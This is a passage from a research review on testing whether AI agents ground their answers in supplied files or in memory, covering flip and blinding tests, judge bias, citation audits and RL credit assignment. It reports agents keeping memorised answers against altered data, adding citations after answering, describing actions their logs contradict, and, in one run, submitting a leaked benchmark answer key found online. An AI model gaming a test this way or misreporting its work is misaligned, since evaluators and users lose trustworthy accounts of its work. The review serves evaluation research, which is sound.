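The multiple-choice format had no option for that admission. In one withdrawal, Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. Sonnet reported that the gene was absent, called its answer a low-confidence extrapolation and gave the official answer, which earned full marks. When they added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the same model chose it on the same data.

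In 486 further runs with this option, the Claude agents never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs, where their average score fell from 77% to 31%. The option had little effect in flip runs, where the data do support an answer. Agents chose it in 6% of those runs, and the share of credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%.

A high abstention rate can also partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRGB Benchmark* that when a prompt tells models to decline if the documents lack the answer, models that are better at following instructions decline more often. Giving models the same option to decline on intact data is a good check on this, and here it showed no indiscriminate abstention.

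### Graders that favour the old answer

To test the graders, Zhang and Li computed a flip AUC. Take one run $r^+$ that followed a flip and one run $r^-$ that did not, and write $M$ for the grader's score. Then

$$\text{flip AUC} = \Pr\big[M(r^+) > M(r^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[M(r^+) = M(r^-)\big].$$

A grader that always scores the run that followed the evidence higher than the run that didn't has a flip AUC of 1, and a grader whose scores don't distinguish the two has 0.5. The benchmark's own score had a flip AUC of 0.11, so it usually ranked the run that didn't follow the evidence higher.

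This figure follows almost entirely from how the benchmark scores answers. It compares them with the original key, so runs that follow a flip score zero. Of all runs, 39% did not follow the flip. These include the 30% that kept the original answer and received full marks, and another 9% that mostly scored zero, tying with the runs that followed. Ties therefore make up about 23% of the comparisons (9/39), and half of that is 0.12. Any benchmark with a fixed key would produce a similar figure.

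The result for LLM judges is more informative, because a judge that sees the analysis could give credit for it. Claude Opus 5.5 received the question, the official answer and a shortened trajectory, but wasn't told that the data might have changed. Its flip AUC was 0.12, compared with 0.10 for a GPT-5.6-Sol judge. On the same runs, the AUCs rose to 0.83 and 0.73 when the prompt added that matching the official answer was not enough and that unsupported answers must score low. In one withdrawal, three agents running in different software each reported that the data contained no samples of deep tooth decay, then named the official gene from its known function. The Opus judge gave each of them 7 out of 10 under the ordinary prompt and 3 out of 10 under the revised one.

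EGA has its own limitation, because an agent gets no credit if its original answer was wrong, even when it follows the data. On a synthetic genetics problem, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 where the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus answered −1.87. Its answer changed exactly as the swap required, but was marked wrong both times. For such problems, Zhang and Li check whether the agent's own first answer changed as the swap should have changed it. On four problems of this type, the Claude agents' answers changed as expected 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%).

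### Editing facts in text

Researchers had been running flips on text for years before this. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. One passage then stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and a model asked whom the country fought in the First World War still answered Germany. Among questions the model had got right on the unedited passage, they counted the share $p_o$ that still received the original answer and the share $p_s$ that received the substitute, and defined the memorization ratio as

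$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

On questions whose answers had appeared in training, this ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The formula leaves out answers that match neither name, which can be common. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an alias, such as Saint Peter with Simon Peter, the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. This was in effect a null edit, so an edit can change a model's answers without contradicting anything the model learned in training.

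*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the method to many retrieved passages at once. It noted that random substitutes of the same broad type are sometimes unreasonable, and also tried substitutes that were valid answers in other question sets.

Whether a model accepts altered evidence depends heavily on the quality of the edit. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, compared word swaps with passages that a language model had written from scratch to support a false answer. Given the word-swapped sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Models mostly accepted the coherent, model-written passages. When two of these were the only evidence, the memorization ratio on one question set was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Clumsy edits therefore partly explain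 earlier findings that models ignore passages.

Xie and colleagues also found that a model is much more likely to keep its answer if some of the evidence still supports it. With one passage supporting the answer and one contradicting it, the ratio rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. An evaluator who edits the Walmart transcript but forgets the quarterly filing would unknowingly be running this mixed test. Zhang and Li avoided the problem by applying each gene edit to every copy of the values in a file.

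Spare copies also complicate a test that *DataTrace* (2026) introduces for agents that trace data faults to their root cause. The first time a tool call returns each piece of gold evidence, the software replaces the result with a message that access is restricted, and the agent carries on. Few agents changed their answers. The rest may have relied on memory or found the same information elsewhere. The researchers also had no repeated runs without masking, so they couldn't separate the effect of masking from ordinary variation.

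Tan and colleagues write each document with a placeholder for the answer, fill it with several values of the right type in turn, and average the scores, so the result doesn't depend on a single edit. Their main experiments used three values per question. A model that answers from memory can match at most one of them, and a lucky guess is unlikely to work three times.

### When ignoring the data is reasonable

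A flip test fails an agent that keeps its answer, but a good scientist might do the same. The gene RHO is active in the eye's rod cells. When Zhang and Li moved its activity to cone cells in the data, Sonnet noticed the contradiction, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. In a real laboratory, a mislabelled column would be more likely than a discovery about rods and cones.

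Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. But agents also had to rate how well the data supported their answer, and most that kept the original answer expressed doubt in that rating. Only 13% of these runs claimed full support, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the flip.

Their other reply is more convincing. Agents followed flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, in 67% of runs, only slightly more often than average. They followed 81% of the flips that moved a gene's activity to another cell type, as with RHO, although those should arouse more suspicion. These percentages are rough because most categories have only three to six questions, but they suggest that implausible data aren't the only data agents reject. Zhang and Li add that the agents were selective, distrusting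 exactly the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

An agent can also follow evidence too readily. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on search results rewritten to support a plausible false answer. On average, the models adopted the false answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases where they had answered correctly without the tool. The second figure was 33% to 40% for four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. An agent with a perfect score on a flip test, which rewards following altered evidence, would adopt the false answer every time in this test.

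Plausibility made a large difference, as it did in Abbas and colleagues' experiment with false dates. Models adopted an invented name or an implausible number 36.9% of the time, and an unrelated answer 12.6% of the time.

The right behaviour depends on what the user asked for. Someone asking what a dataset contains needs an answer based on that dataset, while someone asking which animal first orbited the Earth does not want an error repeated from a corrupted web page. In both cases, the agent should tell the user about the conflict. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored agents on whether they noticed a conflict, tried to resolve it and reported any remaining doubt. Some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicts while working but did not mention the doubt when their final answer was wrong. A flip test would be fairer if it distinguished agents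 that keep the old answer and explain why from those that keep it without explanation.

### Hiding the gene names

If memory is what makes agents ignore a flip, they should follow it more often when they can't recognise the genes. Zhang and Li took ten of the questions that named genes and replaced the names with arbitrary identifiers in the data, question, options and background. The reference statistic still supported the same options. These are the averages for the three Claude agents, in percent:

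| Measure | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87 | 27 |
| Accuracy with data | 94 | 91 |
| Flips followed | 58 | 93 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |
| Benchmark score after a withdrawal | 79 | 52 |

Accuracy without data fell to about chance for four options, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents could evidently do the analysis, and they almost always followed it when they had no answer to remember. The two GPT agents changed in the same way.

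EGA stayed well below 93% largely because agents answered by elimination. After a gene was withdrawn from the dataset, they checked the three that remained, found that none fitted and chose the missing one. One agent wrote that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination". With the names hidden, it must have reached this answer from the data, so the 69% probably understates how much these agents used the data.

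The experiment with hidden names compares the same questions with and without the names, so it is much better evidence about whether memory competes with the data than a comparison between questions the agents answered correctly without data and those they didn't. With names shown, agents followed the flip in 62% of runs on the first group and 57% on the second, so knowing the answer didn't appear to make them less likely to follow the flip. But nearly all the wrong answers without data came from four questions. The Claude agents followed every flip on two of these and none on a third, for which a different and equally defensible analysis exists.

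### Predicting drug development from a name

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, applied blinding to a benchmark they built from public records. They gave Claude Opus 5 a gene, a disease and a dossier of genetic statistics, and asked whether drug development for that pair had advanced beyond Phase II clinical trials. There were 286 pairs, of which 52.1% had advanced. These are the results, in percent:

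| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real names and dossier | 78.3 | 72.5 |
| Meaningless labels and dossier | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| Real names, no dossier | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| False names | 20.2 | 71.1 |

Without the names, accuracy fell almost to the level of always answering yes. With false names, the model was wrong four times out of five but stated about the same confidence as with the real ones, so its stated confidence would not have warned a user of the errors.

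The dossiers seem to contain very little that any reader could use. Brilli and Georgila also trained a simple statistical model on 17 genetic measures from the dossiers, and it predicted the outcome correctly for only 49.5% of these pairs. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the dossier. It suggests that a high score on the benchmark has to come mainly from something other than the supplied evidence.

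That could be general biological knowledge or memory of the recorded outcome. To distinguish the two, Brilli and Georgila used a recall probe, in which they removed the evidence and asked the model to state what the record contains instead of making a prediction. The model could reply "unknown". It gave an answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. These answers agreed with its earlier predictions 93.7% of the time.

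Agreement alone isn't decisive, because a model asked for a record might make a prediction instead. The probe therefore also included a question about how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, a commercial detail that biology doesn't determine. The model's numbers rose with the true ones (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect), even among pairs of similar prominence. The model also labelled 73.4% of the benchmark's pairs as recognised, but only 6.3% of pairs that were absent from the records. These results are good evidence that the model had access to recorded outcomes, but they don't establish which predictions relied on them. Predictions were not significantly more likely to be correct for pairs that the model labelled as recognised.

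### Why deleting the evidence is hard to interpret

In the same study, deleting the dossier raised accuracy by 5.2 points. This might mean that the dossier misled the model, but deletion also shortens the prompt, changes its layout and removes material the model may treat as required. Brilli and Georgila also tried a placebo, which gave each pair the dossier of a different pair, and a version with scrambled numbers. Both gave lower accuracy than no dossier, as the real dossier did. A placebo can show whether the model is using the content only if the evidence it replaces is known to be useful, and the real dossier had little useful content.

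They also ran a positive control to test whether the method could detect use of evidence at all. When they added a line stating the outcome that was correct 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the line was unrelated to the outcome, accuracy was 47.9%, because the model followed it every time. The model clearly responds to a direct statement, but it may still be unable to combine a dozen weak statistics, which is the harder task the control was meant to check.

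An experiment on LitQA2, a set of questions about scientific papers, avoids most of these problems. For 96 questions with a known supporting passage, Brilli and Georgila removed a growing share of the passage's words but never the names, and ran each version with real names and with meaningless labels:

| Words removed | Accuracy with names (%) | Accuracy with labels (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
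| None | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 33% | 95.8 | 94.8 | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1 | 39.6 | 13.5 |

When the model had the full passage, hiding the names did not lower its accuracy, so the replacement labels did not by themselves confuse it. The names helped only as evidence was removed. Published tasks followed the same pattern. Hiding the names did not lower accuracy on questions that include the relevant DNA or protein sequence. On a task that consists mostly of a name and a list of candidate genes, it lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 8.2%, about chance level.

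### What blinding removes besides the name

A name also carries meaning, so a drop in accuracy after blinding doesn't always show that the model was relying on memorised answers. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology firm. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements read the same.

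Wu and colleagues measured this effect without interference from memory. They used earnings calls from after the model's training data ended and asked the model to predict credit-rating downgrades over the following year. The model could not have memorised the outcomes, yet it predicted them better from the original transcripts than from anonymised ones. They attribute about 59% of the loss to the model reading the same passage differently without the names, and the rest to it choosing other passages or losing the relevant one. Benchmark builders will therefore overestimate recall if they attribute the whole drop after anonymisation to it.

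Blinding can also fail because the model can work out the hidden names. Brilli and Georgila replaced gene names with descriptions of what the genes do, which keeps more of the meaning than meaningless labels would, and a model recovered the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions. With meaningless labels, it recovered 2 of 72 genes.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) replaced real names with invented ones that still indicate the type of thing named. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The researchers built two matching collections of over 6,000 linked documents, one with real names and one with invented names, and asked the same 1,200 questions about each. Without the documents, models scored about 20 points with real names and almost nothing with invented ones, so the renaming had kept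 them from answering from memory.

Searching once before answering widened the gap between the collections, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 points. When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten documents, including all the gold ones, the models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Much of the advantage of real names in these experiments therefore came from finding the right documents, not from answering without them. If an agent with a search tool scores lower after blinding, the reason may be only that unfamiliar names are harder to search for.

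### Choosing a test

Flips are the best choice when the evaluator can change the evidence consistently and knows what the new answer should be, because they give a result for each question. For the Walmart question, the evaluator would have to change the explanation in every transcript, filing and note on the disk. The figures would have to change too, since a filing that still reported rising transaction numbers would contradict the new explanation. If this is too much work, the evaluator can pick questions about a single value, such as a contract date, and try several plausible values.

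Blinding works well for collections where names are easy to replace but facts are hard to edit consistently. It would work badly for Walmart, which a model could probably recognize from its revenue figures under any name. Invented names of the right type are usually safer than codes, and the evaluator should ask a model to guess the hidden identities before trusting the result. If the agent has to search for evidence, running the blinded questions with all the gold files supplied also helps the evaluator avoid mistaking a failed search for reliance on memory.

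Withdrawing evidence tests the more practical question of whether the assistant will admit that the files don't contain what the analyst wants. These tests should allow "insufficient data" as an answer and use open-ended questions where possible, so that the agent can't succeed by elimination. If the task is to predict outcomes that are already public, a recall probe is an easy first check, but testing on outcomes from after the model's training is better still.

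Whatever the main test, repeated runs on the original files and runs with a null edit show how much answers vary when the evidence stays the same. To save money, an evaluator can start with the questions that the agent answers correctly in a closed-book run, since it is most likely to use memory instead of the files for those.

The number of questions limits what any of these tests can show. With 18 questions, the 95% interval for the share of flips that Sonnet followed runs from 30% to 74%. With 100 independent questions, it would extend about 10 points either side of the estimate. Eighteen questions are enough to show that agents often ignore changed data, but not to rank one agent above another. Zhang and Li call for larger sets of tasks, and explain that they had to build and check every edit by hand and do a full agent run for each version.

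## Checking what the agent read and what it cites

Evaluators often can't edit the evidence because they don't control it. It may consist of live web pages or a client's records, or the run may already be over, with only a log remaining. The evaluator then has to work from the trajectory. An evaluator can't prove from a single run that an answer depended on a file's contents, but can rule this out if those contents never reached the agent.

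### Auditing a single run

An audit of the Walmart question would go through these steps in order:

1. Record every tool call and the exact text it returned. The software that runs the tools should keep this record. File names alone are not enough, because a search snippet can contain the answer without the agent opening the file, and a tool that shortens long files may leave out the relevant page. Any text that a developer pasted into the prompt beforehand also belongs in the record.
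2. Find where the answer first appears. It may be in the question, in the model's own reasoning or in a tool result. Look for paraphrases and rounded figures as well as exact wording.
3. For each citation, check that the cited passage reached the model before the answer first appeared.
4. Read the passage and check that it supports the claim, for the right company and the right quarter.

Suppose the assistant lists the files and then writes that growth in the early quarters probably came from more transactions and more units sold. It then searches the disk for those words, opens a call transcript that contains them, and cites it. The citation passes step 4 because the transcript supports the claim, but it fails step 3 because the assistant had the explanation before it saw the transcript. The assistant writes nothing about the last quarter until it has opened that quarter's call transcript,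 where management mentions larger average purchases, so that part of the answer may well come from the file.

The order of events suggests where an answer came from but doesn't prove it. The assistant may have treated its first idea as a hypothesis, which it would have dropped if the transcript had contradicted it. *LiveBrowseComp* found that most search queries contained ideas the agent hadn't retrieved, but those ideas may also have been hypotheses. An answer that first appears in a tool result could already have been in the model's memory. The clearest case is an answer that appears in neither the question nor any tool result, because the agent must have recalled it, worked it out or guessed it.

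### Labelling each reasoning step

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of reading into a benchmark called SeekBench. Three experts labelled 190 trajectories containing more than 1,800 steps in total. To label a reasoning step, the annotator looks only at the search results the agent had at that point. The annotator splits the step into single factual premises and looks for a passage that states each one. The step is grounded only if every premise is stated in a passage.

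The reasoning quality index (RQI) is the share of grounded reasoning steps in each trajectory, averaged over trajectories. Write $T_i$ for the number of reasoning steps in trajectory $i$, and let $G_{i,t}$ be 1 if step $t$ is grounded and 0 if not. For $N$ trajectories,

$$\text{RQI} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} G_{i,t}.$$

GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts fairly well (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the researchers used it to label 28,493 more trajectories. All the agents were versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ordinary model with a few worked examples in its prompt had the highest RQI, at only 0.27. Search-R1, which was specially trained to search, scored 0.08.

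These figures understate how much of the reasoning is grounded, because the labelling rules count a step with no factual claims as not grounded. A step such as "I should look up the winner" therefore lowers the score as much as an invented fact does. An agent that alternates between planning a search and accurately summarising the results would have an RQI of 0.5 without making any unsupported claims. So an RQI of 0.27 doesn't mean that 73% of the reasoning came from memory. The scores for steps that summarise evidence are more informative. Search-R1 reached 0.63 on those, so more than a third of them included at least one premise that its search results did not contain.

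Shao and colleagues also removed questions that agents had answered correctly without searching, reasoning that the models had probably memorised them. This makes sense for a study of search, but it excludes the clearest cases of answering from memory, so SeekBench can't show how common they are. On the remaining questions, the agents trained to search were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with clear and sufficient evidence, and 8.4% of the time without it.

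An agent can reach a right answer after ungrounded reasoning. In one trajectory, an agent had to find out who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. According to a search result, the comedian Jack Dee won the first series in March 2001. The agent ignored this, wrote that it still had to work out which series the question meant and who won it, and ran more searches. It eventually answered "Jack Dee", which the benchmark marked correct.

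This is a poor example of answering from memory, because the answer, Dee, had already appeared in a search result, and we can't tell from the run whether the agent depended on it. The agent's hesitation was also reasonable. Channel 5 only took over the programme in 2011, so the question may not have been about the winner of the 2001 series. A rule that marks such doubts as ungrounded can penalise an agent for being careful.

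### Separating what the agent read from what it knew

SeekBench gives agents no credit for remembered facts, but looking up part of a chain of facts and remembering the rest may be sensible. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that agents answer using a closed copy of Wikipedia.

The WebDetective benchmark asks, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The intended route runs from Kane's page to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. WebDetective's questions don't describe the route, whereas many benchmarks would ask for the husband of the stepmother of Kane's brother. The benchmark also masks names across the pages, so that each one becomes visible only when the agent visits the page before it on the route. The list of visited pages then shows exactly how far the agent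 got by reading.

For each missing link, the researchers ask the underlying model to fill in a blank, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent has "knowledge sufficiency" on a question if, for every link, it either visited the page or passed this probe. A separate search score also credits some correct answers given without knowledge sufficiency, if the agent searched and took no more steps than the intended route.

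The published scores make it possible to work out how often correct answers coincided with sufficient knowledge. Write $s$ for the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, $t$ for the number the agent attempted, and $b$ for the number it answered correctly with sufficient knowledge. Song and colleagues report $2b/(s+t)$ as a measure of knowledge use, and a similar score for refusals narrows down $t$. For GPT-OSS-120B, $s$ is 32, $t$ is 173 and the score is 10.73%, so $b$ is 11. The same calculation gives these counts for five of the 25 models, all from 2025:

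| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Correct | Correct with sufficient knowledge | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 101 | 88 | 13 |
| o3-Pro | 142 | 112 | 83 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 148 | 89 | 75 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 145 | 43 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 48 | 11 | 37 |

GPT-OSS-120B lacked at least one link for 37 of its 48 correct answers. About 15 of these count toward the search score as an efficient mix of searching and memory. This split is approximate because the score, which by definition can't be lower than knowledge sufficiency, is lower for two of the 25 models. For the other 22 or so answers, the agent either didn't search or took a longer route. Many of these probably came straight from memory, though the agent may have guessed some or failed a probe on a fact it could still use.

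Qwen3-235B gave only two correct answers without sufficient knowledge, probably because Song and colleagues had used a version of the same model to discard questions that it could answer without evidence. This filter doesn't remove questions that only other models can answer from memory.

The opposite failure was more common. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge on 158 questions but failed to answer 70 of them correctly, and Qwen3-235B failed on 104 of 145. A probe, like a closed-book run, can't show whether the model used what it knew. An analyst who needs a source for every step should ask for separate counts of the links the model read and the links it remembered.

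### When the answer is that something doesn't exist

If the analyst asks whether Walmart's management ever mentioned currency effects, and the assistant answers "no", there may be no passage to cite, so the auditor has to check whether the assistant looked everywhere the information could be. If it read only one of four call transcripts, its answer may be right but is unsupported.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) automates this check. The evaluator lists in advance the documents an agent must consult, and a program compares the list with the log of tool calls. The program also flags documents that the user had no permission to see or that are newer than the date in the question. For claims of absence, the agent's search counts for 70% of the combined score and its answer for 30%.

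In the main case study, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say whether, on a given day, someone had added a page involving an employee called Jamie to an invented company's wiki. The agent said no, citing a meeting and another page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt gave the question and the agent's written answer to two LLM judges, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1.

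The abstract contrasts these marks with a *GroundEval* score of 0.000, which is the score for the agent's wrong answer. The agent's search received partial credit of 0.273, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191. This example shows how convincing an unsupported answer can look, though it isn't a case of a correct answer without evidence.

The comparison was also unfair to the judges, which had neither the log nor the correct answer. A judge with the log might have noticed the missing page. Flynt, the sole author, tested one agent on synthetic data, so the case is a useful warning against grading answers without logs, but it does not measure how often judges fail. Across all 39 questions about absence, the agent's answers scored 0.359 with tools and 0.487 with no documents, so its searches did not help overall.

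### Whether cited pages support the claims

Recent studies have measured citation quality for research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports, fetched the cited pages and used an LLM judge to compare them with the claims. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. Among the open models, the lowest support rate was 24%.

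The share of supported claims fell with more searching. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Their method may understate support. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. When checking relevance, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied when checking support, the judge would have missed facts further down.

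Scores are higher on other benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRBench, where the linked page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so these numbers don't show whether citations are getting better or worse. They also don't show whether the agent used the pages it cited.

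A faulty citation doesn't have to mean that the model answered from memory. Many research systems pass information through several agents. One agent searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report, often without seeing the original pages. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back through three such systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the text that the agent had received:

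1. An LLM judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The judge removes passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. The judge checks the sentence's own citations. They may be missing altogether or cover only part of the support.

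A hallucination in this sense can be true, so the first group includes facts recalled from memory as well as invented ones. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, or about 26% of all errors. Most of the orchestrator's other errors were lost or incomplete citations for material it had received. These shares are approximate, because the automatic method agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

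An auditor needs the log to include what the agents passed to each other, because a page that one agent opened may have reached the orchestrator only as a one-line note, or not at all.

### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations can't reflect how the system reached its answer, even if they support it well. The third step of the audit detects this because the cited source appears after the answer in the agent's log.

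That step is less useful for a RAG system. The system receives all its passages before it writes anything, so the order of events can't reveal post-rationalization, as in the Berlin example. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the assumption that a cited document influenced the answer as critical but unverified.

Wallat and colleagues tested this assumption on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to give answers with citations. They ran the original version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, adding short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" to other documents. When they added the phrase to a document that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, the model then cited that document 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for documents it had cited for something else and 12% for random ones.

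These rates need to be compared with rates from runs in which nobody added a phrase. Khan and Bhuyan made that comparison in their version of the experiment. For relevant but uncited passages, the comparison rate is zero, because without the phrase the model receives its original input and gives its original answer. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, it can be 100%, because the count includes the existing citation. The 55% figure is therefore hard to interpret, while the 57% figure doesn't have this problem.

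Their own rates for relevant but uncited passages were much lower, at about one in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third such set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it was attached to the matching claim. A single percentage for how often models add citations afterwards would therefore be misleading.

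A citation could also move for a more innocent reason. Once the phrase is in the passage, a model told to answer from the passages could cite that passage because it contains those words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and haven't checked by hand how often it happens.

### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't rely on it as a full account of how the agent reached its answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, and it may omit things that influenced the result. A model that recalls the Walmart explanation can still write "according to the transcript". In a review of earlier experiments, Wallat and colleagues report that models depend heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks, but for others they produce it after the answer is already determined.

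Even descriptions of simple actions can be wrong. In Flynt's case study, one judge praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software), but according to the log, the agent had never opened the page in question. Flynt therefore scores the recorded tool calls and the submitted answer, but not the reasoning.

Stated reasoning is still useful for deciding what to check. If an agent writes that it remembers a figure, or that it chose an option by elimination, the auditor has a lead to follow in the log. A statement that the answer came from a file is much weaker evidence, because an agent could write it whether or not it was true.

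### Answer keys that agents find online

An agent can pass every step of the audit and still have no real evidence. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined three of Perplexity's web-search agents. The agents sometimes found copies of the benchmark they were taking, with answers, on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one.

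Such an answer meets all three conditions from the start of the report. The agent opened the page, the page supports the answer, and the answer might well have been different without it. But the page is not evidence for the claim, because it only repeats the answer key. An auditor therefore also has to check whether each source is independent of the test.

Han and colleagues logged every source and searched the web addresses for "huggingface" together with the benchmark's name. These are the shares of questions for which an agent retrieved a copy:

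| Benchmark | Lowest of the three agents (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 1.90 | 4.15 |

For Humanity's Last Exam, the check looks for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". As printed, it would miss "HLE" in capitals. It also can't detect copies on other sites.

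Agents were more accurate on the affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To test this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions from the three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, that loss on 3.4% of the questions would change the overall Humanity's Last Exam score by only about half a point. That is enough to reorder closely matched systems, but far too little to explain most of the agents' gain from searching.

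The rates date from mid-2025 and apply to Perplexity's agents. In the same tests, agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Blocking one site is only a partial fix because papers and blogs reproduce benchmark questions too. Han and colleagues also recommend searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of each question. This would catch exact copies on any site but miss paraphrased questions, so they suggest having people or language models read the trajectories as well.

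## Getting agents to use the evidence they are given

An agent that answers the Walmart question without opening a transcript may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a recalled answer gets the same score as a researched one. Recalling also takes fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for error.

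### What a reward for correct answers teaches

A common training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at one question with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, every step of that attempt gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose an agent attempts the Walmart question five times. In three attempts it finds the call transcript, then answers correctly twice and misreads the transcript once. In the other two it skips the files and recalls the right answer. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct attempt gets a credit of +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. The credits for the three attempts with the transcript total −1, and those for the two from memory total +1. On balance, training has discouraged the agent from finding the transcript. If the two attempts from memory had been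 wrong, the three with the transcript would have totalled about +1.6.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, prove the general rule. With $n$ attempts, of which a share $p$ found the evidence, those attempts receive a total credit of

$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is their accuracy minus the accuracy of the attempts that found nothing. A reward for correct answers therefore teaches an agent to find evidence only to the extent that evidence makes it more accurate than memory does. The formula adds up credit over whole attempts, so it doesn't fully determine how the model's weights change.

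To see what happens in practice, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with Search-R1, a method that rewards correct final answers. They tested it on seven question sets, counting a correct answer as supported if its text appeared somewhere in the search results. They also trained the model with a correction of their own. These are the results, in percent:

| Measure | Before training | Search-R1 | With the correction |
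|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of seven sets | 14.0 | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| Questions where the search results contained the answer | 43.0 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| Correct answers counted as supported, average | 75.0 | 76.9 | 93.4 |
| Same, on MuSiQue | 88.3 | 71.8 | 98.4 |
| Same, on Bamboogle | 84.0 | 42.9 | 96.0 |

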